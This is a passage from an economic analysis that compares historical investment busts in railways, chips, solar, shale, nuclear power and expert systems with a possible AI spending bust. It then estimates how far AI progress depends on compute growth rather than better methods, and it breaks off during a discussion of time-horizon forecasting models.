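Several companies stopped competing in the most advanced chipmaking, but mostly years after the slump. Texas Instruments kept its older factories and stopped investing in the newest technology, while AMD and IBM stopped manufacturing chips. Qimonda, the last European maker of standard memory chips, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, leaving only Intel, Samsung and TSMC of Taiwan developing the most advanced processor technology.

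Rising fixed costs explain these exits better than the dot-com crash does. In 2001, a set of masks, the stencils used to print one chip design, cost $450,000 to $700,000. For the 14 nm generation, a set cost $10 million to $18 million. Only companies that made huge numbers of chips could keep these costs per chip low enough.

### How far the case resembles AI

AI depends on the same chip industry, so this slump is more direct evidence about AI than the railway or fibre busts. It suggests that chip makers can cut capital spending by more than half for two years and still deliver new generations nearly on schedule. The slump was easing by 2004, and a longer one could do more harm.

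The heat limit makes the case harder to apply to AI. The slowdown in processor speed after 2000 had mostly physical causes, though it could be mistaken for an effect of the crash. The limit on clock speed also matters less for AI, because developers can divide most of a model's calculations among thousands of cores. AI chips can therefore keep improving as long as each generation provides more transistors, as their recent gains in performance per dollar suggest. Power remains a constraint, however, because shrinking transistors no longer reduces their power use in proportion to their size.

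Demand for the most advanced chips would probably fall further in an AI bust than it did in 2001. Phones, memory and consumer electronics helped support chip makers then, but an AI bust would hit some of the main buyers of the newest technology. Competition would also put less pressure on manufacturers to keep advancing, because only three companies remain at the leading edge. If one of them postponed its next generation of technology, the delay would matter much more than in 2001.

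## Comparisons across other booms, including technologies that stalled

Railways, optical fibre and computer chips all survived their busts, but people study them because they are still in use. This creates selection bias, since booms whose technology came to nothing are more likely to be left out. Those booms leave few customers or companies behind, so few people remember them.

Suppose 20 technologies go through a bust and ten of them recover. If people remember nine of the ten that recovered but only two of the ten that did not, then nine of the 11 remembered technologies recovered, a rate of 82 percent, compared with 50 percent for all 20.

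The same thing happens within a single boom. Harford (2025) recalls in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that promoters in the 1830s also backed sail-powered trains, and rocket-powered locomotives that would supposedly travel at several hundred miles an hour. Railways have a good record partly because the word "railway" now covers only the designs that worked.

### Technologies with and without bubbles

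One remedy is to choose the technologies first and then find out which of them had a bubble. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch (2019) did this with 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970. Their analogy is that even if every champion racehorse eats a lot of oats, it is impossible to tell whether oats matter without checking what the losers eat.

They identify four things that make a bubble more likely: uncertainty about how anyone will make money from the technology, companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on it (so that investors can bet on it directly), a persuasive story about its future, and an influx of inexperienced investors. They then test these factors on 30 newer technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

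Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in insulin, despite its dramatic effect on children's health, and no boom and bust in polyester or the laser. These cases show that important technologies can succeed without a mania. They are less informative about railways, because insulin did not require a national network before patients could use it.

The study was designed to explain why bubbles form, so it does not measure whether progress continued after the crash. Its 58 innovations came from research on long economic cycles, which had chosen them as economically important, so the sample is unlikely to include many technologies that disappeared.

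Deciding what counts as a bubble can be difficult. Shares in the early Bell telephone company rose from $50 in mid-1879 to $600 within months, after a rival agreed to stay out of the business. An index of telephone shares halved between March 1883 and the summer of 1884, then recovered. Goldfarb and Kirsch cannot say whether the first surge was a bubble, because they do not know enough about who was buying.

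Their comparison of electric lighting in Cleveland and London comes closest to showing how a crash can affect a technology. Both cities used Charles Brush's arc lamps. In Cleveland, wealthy local investors bought shares and mostly kept them. In London, small investors could trade shares easily and had two weeks to pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. The shares then crashed. Parliament, influenced by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the adoption of electric light, and London stayed dark well into the 1890s while Paris and New York were lit.

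The technology kept advancing, but Britain fell behind in using it and missed years of practical experience. Goldfarb and Kirsch concede that this lost experience is hard to quantify. The damage came largely through politics, which the usual arguments about spare capacity or learning curves would not have predicted.

### When a bubble leaves something useful

In *The Bubble Triangle* (2020), William Quinn and John Turner, financial historians at Queen's University Belfast, studied twelve bubbles from 1719 to 2015. They chose cases in which share prices at least doubled in less than three years and then fell by at least half within three years. New companies or securities also had to come onto the market during the boom.

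They suggest that a bubble can encourage more people to start companies and can produce technology that leads to later inventions. Like Janeway, they think that it can pay for projects that careful investors would not, and that it does most harm when banks are exposed to it. According to Wade's (2020) review of their book *Boom and Bust*, they contrast the railway, bicycle and dot-com bubbles, which paid for products of lasting value, with the most damaging bubbles, which tended to start with government policy and often involved heavy bank borrowing.

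Their list gives only limited support to the idea that technology bubbles are safer. Four of the twelve bubbles were tied to new technology, and financial crises followed two of them, the railway mania and the 1920s boom. Crises also followed half of the other eight. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and because all four involved technologies that lasted, the list cannot show how often a technology fails to recover.

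DeLong's point that the builder of a network earns only part of its value applies to other innovations too. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept 3.7 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, argues that ordinary investors therefore provide too little money for innovation, and that manias may make up some of the shortfall.

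That is a good reason to spend more on innovation, but it does not show that an excited crowd will spend the money well. Quinn told Harford that the inefficient layout of Britain's railways has caused problems ever since. Odlyzko considers it debatable whether the public gained more from the 1860s railway mania than investors lost.

### American productivity in the 1930s

The Great Depression was a much deeper investment bust than any of the cases so far, and it affected the whole economy. Real private investment in the United States fell 84 percent between 1929 and 1932, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment* (2024). Investment did not pass its 1929 level until 1940.

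Even so, the economist Alexander Field argues in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that 1929 to 1941 was the most technologically progressive period of the century. He measures progress by multifactor productivity, which is output relative to the combined labour and capital used to produce it. By his calculation, it grew 2.27 percent a year in that period, compared with 1.97 percent in the 1920s and 1.51 percent between 1941 and 1948.

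The growth estimate depends heavily on the end date. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, stopped at 1937 and found growth of only 1.6 percent a year. Field objects that more than 14 percent of workers were still unemployed in 1937, so idle capacity made the economy look less efficient than it was. He prefers 1941, when unemployment was about 10 percent and most wartime spending was still to come.

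Railroads made some of the clearest productivity gains. Their productivity grew 1.6 percent a year in the 1920s and 2.9 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, even though their capital stock shrank after 1931. With little money for new equipment, managers looked for ways to get more out of what they had.

Industrial research expanded throughout the slump. It employed 6,274 people in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle* (Field, 2026). Large companies such as DuPont and General Electric paid for much of this work, and most of them were profitable again well before the war. Governments meanwhile built roads, bridges and airports, which made trucking and distribution more efficient.

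Later estimates make the 1930s look less exceptional. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) makes a fuller allowance for workers' rising education, which Kendrick's data had partly counted as technical progress. It puts productivity growth at 1.86 percent a year between 1929 and 1941, below the 1.98 percent of 1948–60 and the 2.21 percent of 1960–73, but above the average of 1.3 percent for 1899–1941. Progress continued on either estimate, with the same labour and capital producing 31 percent more in 1941 than in 1929 on Field's figures and 25 percent more on those of Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer.

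However, the mix of inventors changed. *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares patents in areas that the Depression hit harder and less hard. In the worst-hit areas, patenting by independent inventors fell sharply and stayed low, mostly because they had lost access to finance. Patenting by large firms rose, particularly among young and inexperienced inventors. The lost independent patents tended to be of lower quality, which may be one reason the national figures held up.

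Productivity figures are averages for a whole economy, so they may not show that a particular technology has stalled. They are better evidence that a country's productivity can keep growing through a collapse in investment than that any particular industry's will.

### Solar panels after 2011

Solar panel makers had a bust in 2011 and 2012. Chinese companies had borrowed heavily from state banks, and the industry could make roughly twice as many panels as the world was buying. Spending on factory equipment fell from about $13 billion in 2011 to less than $4 billion in 2012. Q-Cells of Germany, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent, and Hanwha of South Korea bought most of it. The main subsidiary of China's Suntech failed in 2013, and a smaller Chinese company took it over.

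Solar panels cost roughly $2 per watt in 2010, 75 cents at the end of 2012, 40 cents at the end of 2016 and about 10 cents in 2024. The early part of that fall was too steep for learning alone to explain. Global solar capacity grew from about 40 to 100 gigawatts between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012. Under Wright's law, with a 20 percent learning rate, that growth should have cut prices by about a quarter, but they fell by more than 60 percent. Manufacturers were selling at a loss, and purified silicon had become much cheaper.

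The surviving companies cut their costs to match the prices of the glut. Prices nearly halved again by 2016, while capacity tripled. Wright's law predicted a fall of only 30 percent for that growth in capacity. If the low prices had come only from desperate sellers, they should have risen once the weakest companies had gone.

The best silicon solar cells also became more efficient after the bust. Record laboratory efficiency had stayed at about 25 percent from 1999 through the boom. It rose to 25.6 percent in 2014 and 26.7 percent in 2017, fairly close to the theoretical limit of about 29 percent.

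Unlike telecom equipment makers, solar manufacturers had customers who kept buying. The world installed about 30 gigawatts of panels in each of 2011 and 2012, and about 75 in 2016. As Germany and Italy cut their subsidies, China and Japan increased theirs. Spending on factories collapsed, but public money helped sustain spending on panels.

### Shale oil after 2014

American shale oil is a harder test because its assets wear out quickly. Companies extract the oil by drilling sideways through rock and cracking it with high-pressure fluid, and a typical well's output falls by much more than half in the first year. The price of US crude fell from about $107 a barrel in June 2014 to $26 in February 2016. The number of rigs drilling for oil fell 80 percent, from 1,609 to 316, and more than 100 North American producers went bankrupt.

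US crude production fell by little more than a tenth, from 9.6 million barrels a day in April 2015 to about 8.6 million in September 2016. Shale supplied about half of US production, so even if it accounted for the entire loss, its output fell by less than a quarter. The rule for stocks and flows predicts a collapse. If an oilfield loses 40 percent of its output each year without new wells and has been growing by 20 percent a year, an 80 percent fall in the output added by new wells would cut total output by 28 percent in the first year, and output would keep falling.

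Companies achieved this by getting far more oil from each rig. They drilled longer wells, cracked the rock more intensively and finished wells faster. They also moved their remaining rigs to the best rock and demanded lower prices from their suppliers, neither of which is technical progress. Suppliers raised prices again when drilling recovered, so some of the savings were temporary.

Production passed its 2015 peak within about three years and averaged more than 12 million barrels a day in 2019. Because its wells decline so quickly, the industry depends on investors returning soon after a bust, and the doubling of the oil price between February and December 2016 helped by bringing them back. After a second collapse in 2020, shareholders wanted dividends more than growth, and output took almost four years to regain its previous record.

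### Nuclear power in the United States

American nuclear construction had no such recovery. Electricity companies ordered about 250 reactors, mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s, and later cancelled more than 100 of them, including every one ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade. They then placed no new orders for about 30 years.

Reactors that were already running did much better. Annual output rose from about 250 billion kilowatt-hours in 1980 to more than 750 billion in 2000. Companies finished dozens of plants that were under construction, and operators learned to keep reactors running for more of the year. The fleet's output rose from 56 percent of its theoretical maximum to 88 percent over the same period.

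Buyers wanted these reactors only if they were cheap and ready to run. The Clinton plant in Illinois had cost more than $4 billion to build and sold for $20 million in 1999. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost over $5 billion but never entered commercial service because local and state officials opposed its evacuation plan. A state agency took it over for $1 and dismantled it.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

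The computer industry had an AI boom in the 1980s. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of "if this, then that" rules taken from human specialists. The best-known example, XCON, checked customers' orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts each computer needed. The company estimated that this and related programs saved it about $40 million a year.

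Many developers wrote these programs in a language called Lisp, and several companies sold computers designed to run it, often for around $100,000 each. Symbolics, the leading maker, had sales of more than $100 million in 1986, but the market collapsed the following year. Its rival Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993.

Whether this technology stalled depends on how broadly one defines it. The special computers disappeared, and businesses lost interest in large expert systems, though simpler rule-based programs remained common. Other kinds of AI, running on ordinary computers, continued to improve. Statistical methods steadily improved speech recognition, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

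### Whether lost funding caused the stalls

The nuclear industry's problems began before investment fell. According to figures the Congressional Budget Office published in 2008, reactors begun in 1966 and 1967 cost about twice their original estimates, and those begun in 1974 and 1975 cost almost four times as much as estimated. After inflation, the later group cost more than three times as much per unit of capacity as the earlier one. Growth in electricity demand also fell, from about 7 percent a year before 1973 to 2 or 3 percent afterwards. Companies had already cancelled dozens of orders before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to stricter rules and further delays.

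The loss of orders then made recovery harder, because suppliers closed and experienced engineers and builders retired. When Georgia's Vogtle plant added two reactors, in 2023 and 2024, they were seven years late and cost about $35 billion, compared with an original estimate of $14 billion. South Korea kept building similar reactors, and its official figures show construction costs falling after inflation. Steady orders may have helped, although South Korea also had standard designs and a single state-owned buyer.

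The makers of Lisp machines lost their customers to general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun, which by 1987 could run Lisp well for a fraction of the price. Expert systems had problems that more funding might not have fixed. They failed on cases that their rules did not cover, and the rules needed constant revision. At Digital, about 40 percent of the rules changed every year.

The US Defense Department's research agency cut its AI spending at about the same time, so lost funding probably caused some of the damage to research. But the cuts cannot explain why customers stopped buying a computer that had become slower and more expensive than the alternative.

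### Conditions in each case

Long-lived assets are neither necessary nor sufficient for recovery. Shale recovered even though its wells decline within months, and nuclear construction stalled even though its plants last for decades. Demand separates the cases more clearly, since it kept growing or came back within a few years in every case where the technology recovered, and weakened in both cases where it stalled. However, demand is partly a result of progress, because people buy more of something that is getting cheaper. Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of demand and progress, and these eight are still among the better-remembered ones.

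| Case | Asset lifetime | Running cost against revenue | Who funded research | Growing demand | Willing buyers | Which trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, 1840s | Decades | About half of revenue | Mostly companies and engineers; poorly recorded | Yes | Yes, mostly other railways | Network and use; engineering progress unclear |
| Fibre, after 2001 | Decades for ducts and cable, less for electronics | Extra traffic cheap to carry; some owners failed again | Equipment makers, which cut back | Yes, about 60% a year | Yes, at a few percent of cost | Use and price; frontier slowed |
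| Chips, after 2000 | Several years for machinery | Largest firms still had income to invest | Chip makers, from sales | Yes, after a brief fall | Seldom needed; leading firms kept their factories | Density and price; speed slowed, mainly because of heat |
| US economy, 1930s | Mixed | Most large firms profitable again before the war | Large companies, government and universities | Fell, then recovered | Varied by industry | Productivity |
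| Solar, after 2011 | 25 years or more for panels, much less for factories | Panels almost free to run; many factories lost money | Manufacturers and governments | Yes, with subsidies | Yes, mostly Asian manufacturers | Price, capacity and frontier |
| Shale oil, after 2014 | Most output gone within a few years | Most existing wells worth running | Producers and their suppliers | Yes | Yes, once prices rose | Output per rig; total output after a dip |
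| US nuclear, after 1974 | 40 years or more | Usually covered at finished plants | Government and reactor makers | Much slower than before | Only for cheap, working plants | Output of existing reactors; construction stalled |
| Expert systems and Lisp machines, after 1987 | A few years | Rules costly to maintain | Defence agencies and companies, which cut back | No | Few | Computing and other kinds of AI; the special machines disappeared |

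## How much of AI progress is bought with spending

An AI developer that uses more computing power usually gets a better model, whereas a railway company did not get faster locomotives by laying more track. A spending cut therefore threatens progress in the most capable AI models more directly than it threatened engineering progress on the railways. The damage would depend on how much of the improvement comes from extra compute rather than better methods, and on whether developers can find and use better methods without extra compute.

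*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out the main inputs to AI progress. A model's capability depends on its training compute, its training data and the efficiency of the training method. Researchers improve the method by testing ideas in experiments, which also need compute. AI models now help with this research, and running them takes still more compute. A finished model can often do better on a hard problem if it uses more compute while answering.

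Experiments take up most of developers' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 R&D compute for final training runs. A developer short of money could therefore train a much larger model by cancelling experiments, but only once, and it would learn less about how to train the next model.

### Where the extra compute comes from

The training compute of notable AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because developers spent more. The training compute of leading models has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, and Epoch AI attributes that growth to three sources.

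| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69-fold | 40% |
| Longer training runs | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41-fold | 27% |

The shares are based on logarithms because the three factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6 rather than 4.2 because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model.

More chips cost more money, and part of the gain from faster chips also comes from higher spending, because newer chips tend to be more expensive. Speed per chip has risen by 41 percent a year, but performance per dollar by only about 30 percent.

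A longer training run needs no extra chips, but it makes them unavailable for other work, and a developer that rents them pays for every extra week. This source of growth is also running out. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, and that leading developers will reach that length around 2027.

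### What a flat budget would buy

AI developers' budgets are rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

If a developer that rents its chips froze its budget, and rents followed the cost of new chips, it would get about 30 percent more compute each year. Its largest training run could grow by about 80 percent a year for a while if the developer also kept making runs 1.4 times as long each year (1.3 × 1.4 ≈ 1.8), but the extra compute would have to come from experiments or from serving customers.

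For companies that own their chips, growth would slow more gradually, because the older chips keep working. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year that Epoch AI measured. If buyers then spent the same amount every year, each dollar bought 30 percent more performance than the year before, and no chips were retired, capacity would grow by 80 percent in the first year, 58 percent in the second and 48 percent in the third. Growth would keep falling towards 30 percent.

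### Better methods as a residual

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than compute. Researchers usually calculate it as whatever improvement the extra compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues write the usual model as

C = A × T

where T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and C is an index of capability that would rise in step with compute if methods never changed. If a new model matches an old one's score with a quarter of the training compute, its method is four times as efficient. Economists calculate multifactor productivity in much the same way.

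The best-known estimate, published in 2024 by Anson Ho of Epoch AI and colleagues, is that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. That is about 2.5-fold a year, although people usually quote it as threefold. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training on text. Estimates for all stages of development together range from 3.5-fold to tenfold a year.

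Researchers calculate algorithmic progress as a residual, so the estimate includes every error and the effect of every input they left out. Little reliable information on models' training compute has been available since 2024, so recent estimates of efficiency depend partly on guesses. Better training data also counts as algorithmic progress in this calculation, although developers pay for some of it.

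Better methods were also expensive to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI developers' staff and experimental compute both grew about threefold a year, roughly as fast as efficiency did. If research effort stopped growing, efficiency would still improve, but probably by a smaller percentage each year. Under one simple assumption that fits their figures, constant research effort adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. Efficiency that had been tripling each year would then rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

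### Measuring the frontier on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measure progress from test scores alone, without assuming anything about compute or time. A single benchmark is useful only for a few years, because early models all score close to zero on it and later ones all score close to 100 percent. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

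score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Because the sets of models tested on different benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same test.

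On this scale the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues also found that scores on the scale closely track a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long.

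The scale measures the frontier trend directly but does not explain it. Calculating algorithmic efficiency still requires training compute figures. Ho and colleagues' estimates of that efficiency were higher than earlier ones, though broadly consistent with them. A single number also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that used images.

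The Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, allows a rough division of progress between compute and methods. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in efficiency from better methods has the same effect. Growth in compute of 4.2-fold a year would then add about 9 points a year, and a threefold annual gain in efficiency about 7. If spending stayed flat and compute grew by only 30 percent a year, compute would add less than 2 points. Total progress would fall from about 16 points a year to about 9 if methods kept improving at the same pace.

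According to Epoch AI, the real frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, which is close to the calculated rate. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, so the calculation may give too much credit to training compute. Models with more compute are usually newer, so their higher scores partly reflect better methods.

The calculation also leaves out the compute that a model uses when it answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before replying, which by one estimate helps as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but the extra compute is needed again for every question. Chips have been improving quickly for this purpose. After accounting for memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than raw computing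 capacity. A flat budget might therefore buy more growth in capacity for answering questions than for training models.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these estimates assume that a better method is equally valuable in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small language models by changing one component at a time and measuring how much compute a model needed to predict text to a given accuracy. Most improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they cut it by a factor of 7.9, including the switch from the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, to today's Transformer design. Multiplying the separate gains would have suggested 21.7. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, far short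 of 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Text is never fully predictable, so a model's prediction error cannot fall below a certain floor, which they put at 1.9. Above that floor, the error followed the rule

L − 1.9 = k ÷ Tᵃ

where L is the error, T is training compute, k is a constant, and a is 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removed about 19 percent of the Transformer's avoidable error but only 14 percent of the LSTM's. This difference compounds. By these figures, the amount of compute that the Transformer saves nearly doubles, as a multiple, with each tenfold increase in scale.

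Refinements to the Transformer since 2017, by contrast, helped by about the same factor at every size. When the researchers put several older components back into a modern Transformer, the exponent a was still 0.089.

The other method whose benefit grows with scale is a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. A 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The earlier rule was based on small models, where it wasted little compute, but the waste grew as models got larger.

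Gundlach and colleagues extended their results to the compute budgets of 2023.

| Improvement | Compute saved at 2023 scale | Share of the gain (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch from LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better split between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two methods that work better at larger scale account for 88 percent of the gain. At the small scale of the experiments, total progress since 2012 may have been only about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in computer chips that Moore's law would have produced in ten years.

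The total of 3,360 is very uncertain, because the 2023 budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than those of the biggest experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to almost 36,000, even with the error at small scale held at its measured value. The two scale-dependent methods still provided most of the gain in every version. Better tuning of LSTMs might also narrow their gap with Transformers, since researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers but have rarely tried to scale up LSTMs.

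The estimate is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data or untested improvements might explain the rest, but the 22,000 may also be too high. Parker Whitfill, an economist who studies AI progress, argues that the figure is biased because developers with more compute also tended to have better methods. Correcting for this could reduce it to about a tenth, which is less than Gundlach and colleagues' total.

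Because efficiency gains depend on scale, a steady rate of progress is also hard to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. They calculate that the models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but every model is twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that comparison there is no progress across the series.

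If most gains depend on scale, limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress. A developer whose training runs stopped growing would no longer get more benefit each year from its existing methods. It would also find it harder to discover new ones, because a design that saves a great deal at large scale may look mediocre, or even harmful, in a small test. The 7 points a year from better methods in the earlier calculation would also shrink, so flat spending would leave less than 9 points in total.

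### Whether scaling shaped the methods

Cunningham and colleagues accept that the simple equation C = A × T does not fit the past. They give an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here better methods help only while there is enough compute to use them. If methods (A) and compute (T) are both 10, capability is 100. If A rises to 1,000, capability stays at 100 until T also rises.

But they also suggest that the causation could be reversed, and that AI companies may have developed methods that favour scale because they were scaling up. A company that expects a much bigger budget next year has good reason to look for methods that work well with that budget. If compute had been scarce for a long time, companies would have had no way to test such methods and more reason to get better results from small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If so, a lasting limit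 on compute would redirect research, and algorithmic progress could continue.

American railroads in the 1930s and shale producers after 2014 adapted in this way, getting much more out of limited equipment once money was short. These cases make the argument plausible, but they do not show how large the neglected gains in AI might be. Gundlach and colleagues' results cannot show this either, because the methods they tested all came from a period when compute was growing fast.

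The two readings differ mainly about later years, when researchers would have had time to change direction. In the first months after a sudden cut, developers would still be using methods designed for growing budgets. How far researchers changed direction would also depend on their expectations, since a company that thought the bust would be short might keep working on methods for large training runs and wait for the money to return.

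AI models could also do more of the research themselves, which would reduce the need for staff but not for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress could accelerate without any growth in staff or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15 percent more productive. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. That figure is probably too high, and even so it implies a gain of only about 9 percent per point, because models had gained roughly 16 points since early 2025. But the gain per point has been growing and could pass 15 percent later.

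There is some evidence that automated research soon runs into diminishing returns. In one test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, sooner than it did for human researchers.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The frontier trend depends on models that do something new, but the abilities AI already has are also getting cheaper, much faster than prices fell in any of the earlier booms. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's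 GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents.

The 13-fold figure is an average over five benchmarks since 2023 (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*). Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in game-based puzzles.

Other methods show prices falling more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a fixed level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that quality-adjusted prices roughly halved each year. One likely reason for the difference is that Roodman and Bye followed only the cheapest model that reached each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market.

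As with computer processors after 2004, the result depends heavily on how researchers measure quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changes Zhu's estimate by about two thirds. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models generate much more text for each task. A customer who always uses the latest reasoning model may see no savings.

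If chips deliver 30 percent more performance per dollar each year, they explain only about a tenth of the 13-fold fall on a logarithmic scale. The rest must come from more efficient models, better software for running them and lower profit margins.

Much of the fall in the cost of reaching a given score depends on new frontier models. Just after a model first reaches a score, the cost of that score falls 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls only 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge extra for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If developers stopped advancing the frontier, no new scores would enter this early phase of rapid decline, and within two years the average decline would slow from 13-fold a year to 4.7-fold or less. Even that would be far faster than the fall in internet transit prices after the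 telecom crash, which was about 1.8-fold a year at its fastest.

The slower rate might not last either, because developers were still training new frontier models throughout the period Roodman and Bye studied. Developers often train small, cheap models on the answers of larger ones. Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If developers stopped training new frontier models, small models might catch up in about a year and then have nothing better to learn from. Further savings would have to come from chips, software and new training methods. Small models cost much less to train, so developers could afford to keep improving them on a reduced budget.

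A bust could also change prices without any change in the technology. Investors who cover an AI company's losses are subsidising its customers, and prices could rise when they stop. Idle chips would push prices down, as unused fibre did after 2001.

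## Models of AI progress under slower compute growth

Extra compute has produced much of AI's past progress, so slower growth in compute should mean slower progress. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much slower. They have mostly modelled compute growth that tapers off over several years, which is much gentler than a bust.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated how slower compute growth would affect AI's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete half the time. They used measurements from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR reported in 2025 that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

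### Two equations for the time horizon

The first equation links the time horizon to training:

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is a function that the researchers have to work out from data. The second equation describes how methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed of improvement and E is the compute used for experiments. The number λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a constant amount of experimental compute adds the same absolute amount of efficiency every year. If β is higher, it adds less each year.

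In the second equation, progress depends only on experimental compute, not on human or AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues think this is plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and say they also chose it to keep the model simple. The assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods faster and faster without needing more chips.

If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, so all three grow together. The two equations then combine into one:

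growth of Y = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where e is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1 percent more training compute with the same methods. These growth rates are logarithmic, so fourfold growth a year (two doublings) is twice as fast as twofold growth (one doubling).

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and data from Epoch AI. Both its compute and the time horizon of its models grew at roughly constant rates between 2018 and 2025. In this model, that is possible only if e is also constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of R&D compute, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

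The claim that compute caused the longer time horizons comes from the model's assumptions. The two steady trends do not prove it, because any two quantities that grow at constant rates will look proportional. Economists struggle to tell Wright's law from a simple time trend for the same reason.

### The test on two model families

To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues needed AI models that differed in training compute but not in method, so they used two families that each come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If e is constant, a graph of time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic scales, should show a straight line for each family, and the two lines should have the same slope.

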